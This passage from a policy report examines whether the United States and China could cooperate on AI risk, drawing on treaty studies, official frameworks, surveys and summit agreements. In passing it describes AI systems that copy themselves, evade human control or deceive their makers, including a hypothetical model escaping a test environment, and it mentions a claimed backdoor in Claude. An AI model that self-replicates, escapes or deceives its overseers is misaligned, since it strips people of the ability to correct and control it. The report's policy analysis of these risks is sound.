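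Martínez's method also gets around censorship, because it relies on satellite records of something closely related to economic activity rather than on officials' honesty. Outsiders can sometimes detect a large AI data centre by its size and electricity use, but they can learn little from these about what a model can do.

### Arms agreements between adversaries

Studies of military agreements are closer to the AI problem but draw on fewer cases. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

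Vaynman, whose earlier work with Coe explained why inspection can prevent agreement, argues that changes of leader and public unrest make arms control between adversaries more likely, because they create uncertainty about what a rival will do next. States that used to rely on an informal understanding may want a written agreement with light monitoring as a precaution. States that had expected each other to cheat may see a chance of cooperation, but demand strict verification in case they are wrong. The INF Treaty, which has a long chapter in her book, seems to fit this second path. Gorbachev's rise gave Washington some reason to think Soviet policy had changed, but not enough to do without inspectors.

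This finding complicates the view that stable leadership is best for treaties. In the Intelligence Rising exercises, however, a change of American president tended to disrupt agreements. Both findings could be right, since a new leader can open talks that a predecessor would have refused, but can also abandon agreements the predecessor signed. A change of leader in the United States or China might create an opportunity for an agreement, but neither government can safely wait for such a change if AI is advancing quickly.

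The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has received more statistical attention than most arms agreements. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tabulated 13 earlier quantitative studies, as reported in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Six of the studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

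Countries with no interest in nuclear weapons were the most willing to join the NPT, so it is difficult to isolate the treaty's own effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by using each state's record on other treaties to estimate its willingness to make commitments. They still found that NPT members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The correction helps, but a state might join many treaties and still have a particular reason to want nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has now joined, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which never did, are not a typical comparison group.

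CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. It says the treaty may work because information about other states makes cheating riskier and because domestic politics can help hold governments to their commitment.

For AI, the most important limitation is that the NPT lets the United States, China and three other countries keep nuclear weapons, and requires only that they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Even a large effect on other countries would therefore be weak evidence that the two leading AI powers could restrain themselves. It would be better evidence that they could jointly keep dangerous systems from spreading to others.

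### Do treaties achieve their aims?

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and examined 24,096 records. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones.

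Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes. For example, Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may seek diplomatic credit for signing while facing few consequences for not complying.

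Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. This suggests that an AI treaty relying only on reports and meetings may be ineffective, although the procedures in some of the treaties studied may have demanded much less than an arms inspection does.

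Hoffman and colleagues' averages also hide large differences. The Montreal Protocol, for example, is a successful treaty in a field where treaties had no measurable effect overall. To compare outcomes as varied as pollution and child labour, the team measured how far each result differed from zero relative to its statistical uncertainty. This measure is better at showing whether researchers detected an effect than how large or valuable the effect was.

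Poirier told the magazine Nautilus that agreements among fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact than those with hundreds of participants. This is mildly encouraging for talks between two AI powers, but the countries in the small groups may have already agreed with each other.

The review also found larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal steps that follow. But governments may sign soon after deciding to change their behaviour anyway, in which case the change would be wrongly attributed to the treaty.

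### The selection problem

Compliance figures are hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to write. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, challenge scholars who had concluded that states usually keep their agreements without much enforcement. Those scholars attributed most violations to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or events beyond a government's control, and recommended technical help and better dispute procedures rather than punishment.

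Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less but switches to easier music may make no more mistakes than before, and a careless observer could conclude that rehearsals are useless. Similarly, states may comply with a treaty because they have agreed to very little. Downs and colleagues call the missing measure "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

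Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement if the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Some of the evidence in these studies comes from Cold War agreements. The interim SALT agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish the launchers it had under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, required some cuts in launchers but would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%. Good compliance with such terms is weak evidence of whether either side would give up weapons it wanted.

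Downs and colleagues accept that the INF Treaty and the later START agreement, which cut warheads by 40%, were deeper, but object that the Soviet system used for comparison no longer existed by then. This objection is convincing for START, which the two sides signed in July 1991, months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is weaker for the INF Treaty, because the Communist Party still ruled in 1987 and gave up missiles it had only recently deployed.

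Democracies also cheated when a treaty demanded more of them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s limited large warships. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and that a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Japan's violations were more systematic, but neither country's violations look like administrative mistakes.

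A change in enforcement seems to have helped reduce oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. One day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. Compliance with the new rule was easier to check as well as to enforce, so the case doesn't show which change mattered more.

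### Applying the findings to AI

Trade treaties have the best record, but they deal with an easier problem. A government can usually see that its partner has raised a tariff, and can raise its own in reply. In the tariff example, each future period counts for 95% as much as the one before. A permanent loss then weighs 19 times as much as the same loss in one period, so fear of it can deter cheating even when the one-off gain is large. If each period counted for only half as much as the one before, a permanent loss would weigh the same as a loss in one period. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI within a few years might discount the future this heavily, because its rival might soon be unable to retaliate.

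Human rights treaties also differ from AI agreements in how violations affect the other parties. When a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments often lose little and have a weak incentive to act. A dangerous AI system could harm the other parties directly, so they would have more reason to enforce a limit. But if an AI agreement covered only how each country supervised its own companies, other governments might notice violations as rarely and respond as weakly as they do under human rights treaties.

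Studies of arms treaties are the most relevant to AI agreements, but many concern weapons that governments owned and could count. AI is a new technology led by two states, and no sample contains many comparable pairs. The studies of regime type also compare different pairs of countries rather than one pair over time. The United States has been a democracy and China a one-party state throughout their relationship, so that difference alone cannot explain why they cooperate in some years and not in others.

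The selection problem weakens the case for common fear less than one might expect. Downs and colleagues accept that states can cooperate deeply with little enforcement if changed circumstances make cheating less attractive. They even think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Such a change would have occurred if a government became persuaded that racing could by itself destroy it. Evidence of this would be a sacrifice that departed from its earlier plans, such as cancelling a training run that it could afford and had expected to win an advantage. A promise to continue the safety tests that its companies already perform would not be enough.

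## Whether both sides recognise the risk: official texts and surveys

A government that believed racing to develop AI could destroy it would have a reason to hold back even if it distrusted its rival. Neither the American nor the Chinese government publishes its private assessments, so outsiders have to judge whether their leaders believe this from official documents, joint statements by scientists and opinion surveys. These sources show that experts in both countries, and some of the officials they advise, take catastrophic AI risks seriously, but they provide much weaker evidence that the leaders do.

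### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 documents from early 2024 and before, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. The set included regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of them then rated how far the countries agreed on each topic:

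| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias and discrimination; models that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

The strongest agreement is about ordinary product quality. Both countries want users to know what an AI system is doing and want the system to work as intended, which they would want even if AI could never cause a disaster. Catastrophic risk appears mainly under "dangerous capabilities", one of eight categories, which covers help with weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, and systems that copy themselves or evade human control.

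Within that category, the two countries were closest on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they approached even these differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese testing benchmark listed hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refused to discuss a named poison could pass a content test and still help a skilled user produce it by answering a series of innocent-looking questions.

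Concern about AI persuasion was widespread in the American documents and rare in the Chinese ones. China showed some concern about systems that evade human control, but the United States showed much more. One Chinese draft standard from 2024 mentioned AI-made chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

The two countries agreed less on how to respond to AI risks than on which risks concerned them. Overlap was strong only on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and other interested groups. It was weak on risk assessments, legal liability and the disclosure of information, which is a bad sign for any agreement that depends on governments reporting their own problems.

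The American half of the comparison is also out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents. The most important of these documents was Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that much of American AI policy has continued under Trump. But the main continuities they list are competition over technical standards, limits on chip exports and some willingness to talk to China, none of which shows concern about catastrophe.

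### China's official and semi-official frameworks

The most informative Chinese text on extreme risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Its main publisher was TC260, a committee under China's internet regulator that writes many of the country's technical standards on AI. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes the framework's warning that terrorists could use AI to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework also warns that AI systems may one day acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control".

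Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, think the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience, not to impress foreigners. Officials released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the week after, and TC260 had quickly begun turning the first version into technical standards. The framework also proposes countermeasures, such as keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and installing "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

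But the framework lists nearly 30 risks, and it isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. They also think Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

Other Chinese sources give a similar picture. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI but gave this medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 Chinese report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) deals mostly with nearer-term problems such as data leaks. It also proposes limits on how far agents can act alone.

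China is making some practical preparations too. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how the authorities are extending the country's emergency system to AI, although much of the technical work remains to be done. Chinese experts have also not agreed on what they would be preparing for. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing.

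The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than TC260. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI that sets "red lines" no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The lab also tests models against these lines, and in the first round it reported that no leading model had crossed a red line, though most were in the warning zone for persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates the tests, which now cover cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, AI research without adequate control, and self-replication. This work shows that researchers close to the Chinese state have studied catastrophic risks in detail, but it does not oblige other Chinese developers to stop at a red line.

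### Binding and voluntary texts

Set beside Western and South Korean texts, the Chinese frameworks name more dangers than some binding laws do:

| Text | Extreme dangers it names | Compute threshold | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 Framework 2.0 (China, 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, among many other risks | None | No |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework (China, 2025) | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, loss of control | None; its limits depend on what a model can do | No |
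| Executive order on advanced AI (United States, June 2026) | Mainly cyberattacks | None reported | No |
| AI Act (European Union, 2024) and its code of practice (2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, all in the code | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Act does; the code is voluntary |
| AI Framework Act (South Korea, in force since January 2026) | Risks to life, safety and rights in general | 10²⁶ FLOP, with other criteria | Yes |

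GCSP explains that the American order on voluntary access to models before release deals mainly with cybersecurity. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that the order and its accompanying presidential memorandum together cover critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious users. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft bill that would set a compute threshold but has no legal force as a draft.

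The European Union has the strictest of these rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must assess and reduce the model's dangers and report serious incidents, or risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. South Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to impose none for at least the first year. Neither law covers purely military systems.

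The strictest national or European rules come from governments whose companies do not lead in AI, while the US and Chinese governments rely mostly on voluntary texts for extreme risks. American states are a partial exception. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous attacks or crimes, or a model that evades control.

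### Whether the powers agree on four risks

In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group argued that the major powers are converging on four extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) covers jurisdictions including the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

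The official texts give good evidence that both sides recognise the risks of cyberattacks and weapons. The evidence is weaker for loss of control, which Chinese, European and Californian texts name but the federal American order does not focus on.

The claim is weakest for manipulation. The four risks closely match the list in the EU's code of practice, and METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model policy that companies can adapt, uses the same list. But California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation, as does Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers only chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks as severe risks in April 2025. Chinese regulators worry about AI's influence on public opinion, but they deal with it mainly by controlling content, which American negotiators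 would probably not accept as a common safeguard. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

GCSP also sees a rough consensus on compute, and says that TC260 has a special tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ FLOP. This seems to be wrong. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes five risk levels based on how intelligent a system is and where and how widely people use it, but mentions no compute figure. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) did suggest registering systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reached "a certain threshold", but gave no number.

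TC260 has since drafted a standard for grading AI applications, which Mok dates to 15 July 2026 (*Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, 2026). It also has five levels, and an application's highest risk determines its level (China Briefing, *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*). Because the draft grades applications, the same model could be low-risk in a video game and high-risk in a power station.

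A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the European threshold but below the Korean and Californian ones, and in China its grade would depend on its use. Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group, proposes an international threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the top of which is a hundred times the European figure.

Waslekar also described a wider disagreement in March 2026. In CGAIG's *Interview with Sundeep Waslekar* (2026), he said that Western and Global South countries worried about different AI risks, and that this had hindered cooperation. His two statements are compatible, because governments can list the same dangers and still rank them very differently. A government can easily add a danger to a list, so its ranking is a better guide to what it would give up, but few of these texts rank the dangers.

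His group's proposed compact would focus on two "ultimate dangers", weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control. That is a more realistic basis for agreement than all four risks, since it leaves out manipulation. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* claims only that seeing the same threat may be enough to get the two rivals to negotiate. The official texts are consistent with that, but they give little reason to expect more than talks.

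### Joint statements by scientists

Leading scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. Chinese and Western researchers have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023. Early participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. At Ditchley Park in England, they called for coordinated global action. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that also included Geoffrey Hinton proposed red lines for AI. These would bar any system from copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power improperly, helping design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceiving its makers and regulators, but they did not cover mass manipulation of the public.

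Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, also collected public statements that technical and policy leaders made outside these meetings. They found experts in both countries who worried about AGI, very rapid self-improvement by AI and systems that escape human control. A collection like this can't show how common such experts are.

The signatories of the dialogues spoke for themselves, not for their governments. Official support for scientific reports is uneven. According to Liu and Yuan (2026), in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, more than 100 experts worked on that report, and the list of countries that nominated its advisers includes China but not the United States. UN News (2026) describes a newer United Nations panel of 40 experts, who also serve in a personal capacity. The panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic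 harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The United States had voted against the panel's appointment.

These statements are also less independent than they look. Bengio helped lead the dialogues and chaired the international report. Concordia AI co-wrote the Shanghai framework, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues and spoke at the launch of the Strategic Foresight Group's study. Siddiqui works for the organisation that runs the dialogues, and his team used a Concordia AI report to find Chinese documents. Epistemic communities often begin as small circles like this, so the overlap is not a reason to dismiss their members' views, but it does mean that the statements are not separate confirmations that China and the United States see the danger alike.

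Chinese research on the subject is no longer limited to the people who attend such meetings. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months. Eleven research groups produced a substantial share of them.

### What the public thinks

In most surveys the Chinese public is much more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States, with about 1,000 people answering online in each country. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 51% of 5,410 American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 11% were more excited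 than concerned.

Neither question mentioned catastrophe. A person who expects AI to improve medicine and education may still think it could kill millions of people, and someone who dislikes AI may worry only about losing their job.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. Mentioning proof of safety probably raised support for waiting, because few people will say they favour something unproven and uncontrollable.

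Nick Corvino and a colleague at Peking University ran one of the few Chinese surveys that asked about extinction. In April 2024 they questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. When the students rated possible causes of human extinction, AI with the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Yet 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

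Many of these students therefore wanted rules and cooperation without being very afraid of a catastrophe. South Korea is a similar case. Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, not including China. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in the survey, compared with 50% of Americans. Yet South Korea has a binding national law on advanced AI, and the United States does not. Public fear seems neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation.

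### What researchers and officials think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers. 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences responded in autumn 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more.

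These estimates are less reliable than they look. Another group of researchers answered a question about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. A disaster cannot be more likely from one cause than from any cause, so the wording of the questions probably affected the answers. Only a minority of the people contacted took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer.

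An earlier survey by Grace's team suggests that researchers trained in Asia expected powerful AI sooner. In 2016 their median estimate was that machines would outperform people at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for researchers trained in North America. The survey was small and came before modern chatbots, so it is a poor guide to current opinion.

There is much less evidence about officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Most supported government oversight of AI, and after ChatGPT's release this included most Republicans. Many also said they felt unprepared to make decisions about AI. But local officials do not negotiate with China, and the dangers they expected were mainly surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Nobody seems to have published a survey of national officials in both countries that uses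 the same questions about catastrophic AI risk. The closest evidence on the American side comes from RAND's exercises, where participants disagreed about whether losing to China was the greater danger.

### Surveys under censorship

Chinese respondents may not feel safe saying what they think. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) tested this with a list experiment in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* People in one group receive a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in a second group receive the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% must agree with the sensitive one, although nobody has revealed their own view. When asked directly, over 90% of Chinese respondents routinely say they support the government. In the list experiments, support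 was between 50% and 70%.

Questions about AI are less dangerous to answer than questions about the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller. Its direction is uncertain. The government promotes AI throughout the economy, so criticising AI might seem disloyal. But official texts also warn that AI could escape human control, so a respondent who says the same takes little risk. The students in Beijing named surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, which suggests that they were not simply giving safe answers.

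Censorship can also change what people believe. If Chinese media mostly report AI's benefits and play down accidents, a survey may accurately record an optimism that more open reporting would reduce, and changing how the questions are asked cannot correct for this.

Online samples also miss people who are rarely online. Ipsos warns that its respondents in China are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Such people may have more to gain from AI, so the Chinese figure of 83% probably shouldn't be read as a national average. Students at two elite universities are even less typical, but some will become officials or AI researchers, and their opinions may eventually matter more than the average citizen's.

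All these surveys are also older than the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinion in both countries.

### Three expectations about AI's future

People who recognise the same danger may draw opposite conclusions from it because they expect different things from AI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, distinguish these views:

- Dominance: whoever first builds superintelligent AI will be able to control it, and will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.
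- Extinction: people will lose control of superintelligent AI, which will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity.
- Replacement: AI will take over much of the work that people do, but it will neither make one state supreme nor end civilisation.

Suppose a model copies itself out of a test environment onto other computers. A government that believes in dominance would see that the technology is becoming powerful, tighten security and speed up development. One that fears extinction would want to stop such projects everywhere, including its own. One that expects replacement would see the escape as a serious product fault that the company should fix before selling the model. All three could truthfully tell foreign diplomats that they took the incident seriously.

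Many influential Americans hold the dominance view. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises policymakers and think tanks who believe that whoever first builds something like AGI will win. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments because AI could soon change the balance of power among nations. Anthropic also often warns about catastrophic AI risks, so an organisation can fear both AI itself and a rival's use of it.

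China's public position is closer to the replacement view. Its leaders want AI to raise productivity across the economy, and the think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority apparently saw it as a distant problem. Some Chinese scholars also reject the Cold War comparison that many American arguments rely on. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su and Jia (2025) argue that AI differs in substance from nuclear technology, and that treating China and the United States like the two Cold War superpowers ignores everyone else. But official thinking in China is mixed. Sheehan and Singer note that the Party fears AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's control.

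Such differences can make each side suspicious of the other's warnings. An American who expects dominance may see a Chinese proposal for limits as a way to catch up. A Chinese official who expects only replacement may think American talk of superintelligence is marketing or an excuse for export controls. Some officials in Beijing first reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model in much the same way.

New evidence could also affect the two governments differently. In both the dominance and extinction views, superintelligence is coming and will be immensely powerful. They differ mainly on whether its owners can control it. Good evidence that owners can't control it might therefore move a government that expects dominance from racing to restraint. A government that expects replacement would first have to be convinced that AI will become that powerful, and learning this could make it race. Before trying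 to frighten Beijing with the power of future AI, American officials would need some way to show that its builders could not control it.

The categories simplify a good deal. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between them. Governments also contain people of every view, so a new president or a promotion in Beijing could change official policy without any new evidence about AI.

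### Whether the people who recognise the risk decide

Xiao, deputy director of CISS, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments make policy and manage crises.

Some experts in China can reach the leadership. Researchers and companies helped write TC260's framework under the guidance of the internet regulator. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo on AI. At a conference in Shanghai three months later, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. But China Media Project notes that the Party's goals for AI tightly constrain what individual scientists and companies can do. An expert who advised a pause would be arguing against a national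 priority, and foreigners might never learn whether the leaders had listened.

American experts can criticise the government openly, and some run the companies that build the most advanced models, but their influence depends on who is in office. Biden's order required developers to report very large training runs. Vice President Vance later told an international audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Trump has since issued an order asking developers to cooperate.

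Both governments have acted readily when they could link an AI danger to the other. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database claimed Anthropic's Claude contained a backdoor, and that Alibaba then banned its internal use. American officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese models. These measures show real concern about the other side's AI products, but a state can act on that concern without limiting its own developers.

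Shared risk appreciation also requires each government to know that the other is worried. Sheehan thinks leaders who know nothing about the other side's tests and safeguards will assume it is racing recklessly. The regular talks he proposes could show what the other side's experts understand, but not whether its leaders would act. When Xiao wrote in early September 2026, the two governments had not held an official AI dialogue since May 2024. Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the next one, so American officials had little evidence of which dangers it considered most urgent.

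## What governments have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed several times that advanced AI is dangerous and that they should talk about it. They also promised to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to the United States, ruled out one military use of AI. None of these agreements is legally binding or limits how capable a system either country may build.

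### From Bletchley to the United Nations panel

On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The governments recognised that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies to reduce them, while accepting that each country's approach might differ. The declaration had no legal force, and nobody was assigned to check what the signatories did.

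The summit led to the international scientific report that Bengio chairs. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release. Chinese officials attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign its ministerial statement, in which 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds for severe AI risks.

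Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official AI dialogue to that meeting. American and Chinese officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected strongly to American controls on AI chips.

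China's delegation came mainly from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, while the United States sent technical experts. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame this mismatch for turning the discussion towards politics and trade. The mismatch may have worsened the problem, but Chinese engineers would probably also have been told to bring up the chip controls.

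On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published the statement in its own account of their meeting in Lima, and neither signed anything. The United States had already adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, so the leaders had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. The statement included no way to check compliance. It had some value because China had not publicly made this commitment before, but it is weak evidence that either government gave anything up.

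American policy changed when Trump returned to office. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a non-binding statement calling for open, inclusive and safe AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security. Vice President Vance objected to heavy regulation and warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian governments.

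In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the Dialogue's first full meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence but may not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue is a forum for exchanging views and cannot make rules. Both mandates exclude military AI. The United States opposed both bodies despite these limits. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

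| Multilateral step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Endorsed |
| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |

The dangers named at Bletchley had not shrunk by 2025, so the American refusals reflect a change of president more than a change in the risk. China's support for the Paris statement and the UN panel is also easy to explain without fear of AI, because neither limits Chinese developers and both give Beijing a larger role in international discussions of AI than the American-led groups did.

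### Beijing, May 2026

News reports disagreed about whether Trump and Xi signed anything on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The official texts suggest that they agreed only to talk. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and poultry imports, but has nothing on AI. In *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), a long account of the summit published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang named eight fields for more exchanges, including public health and tourism but not AI.

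On 19 May, in reply to a journalist, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the Chinese and US presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. US Treasury Secretary Bessent had described a narrower purpose, a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from terrorists, criminals and others outside government. Neither government published an agenda or a text that the leaders had approved.

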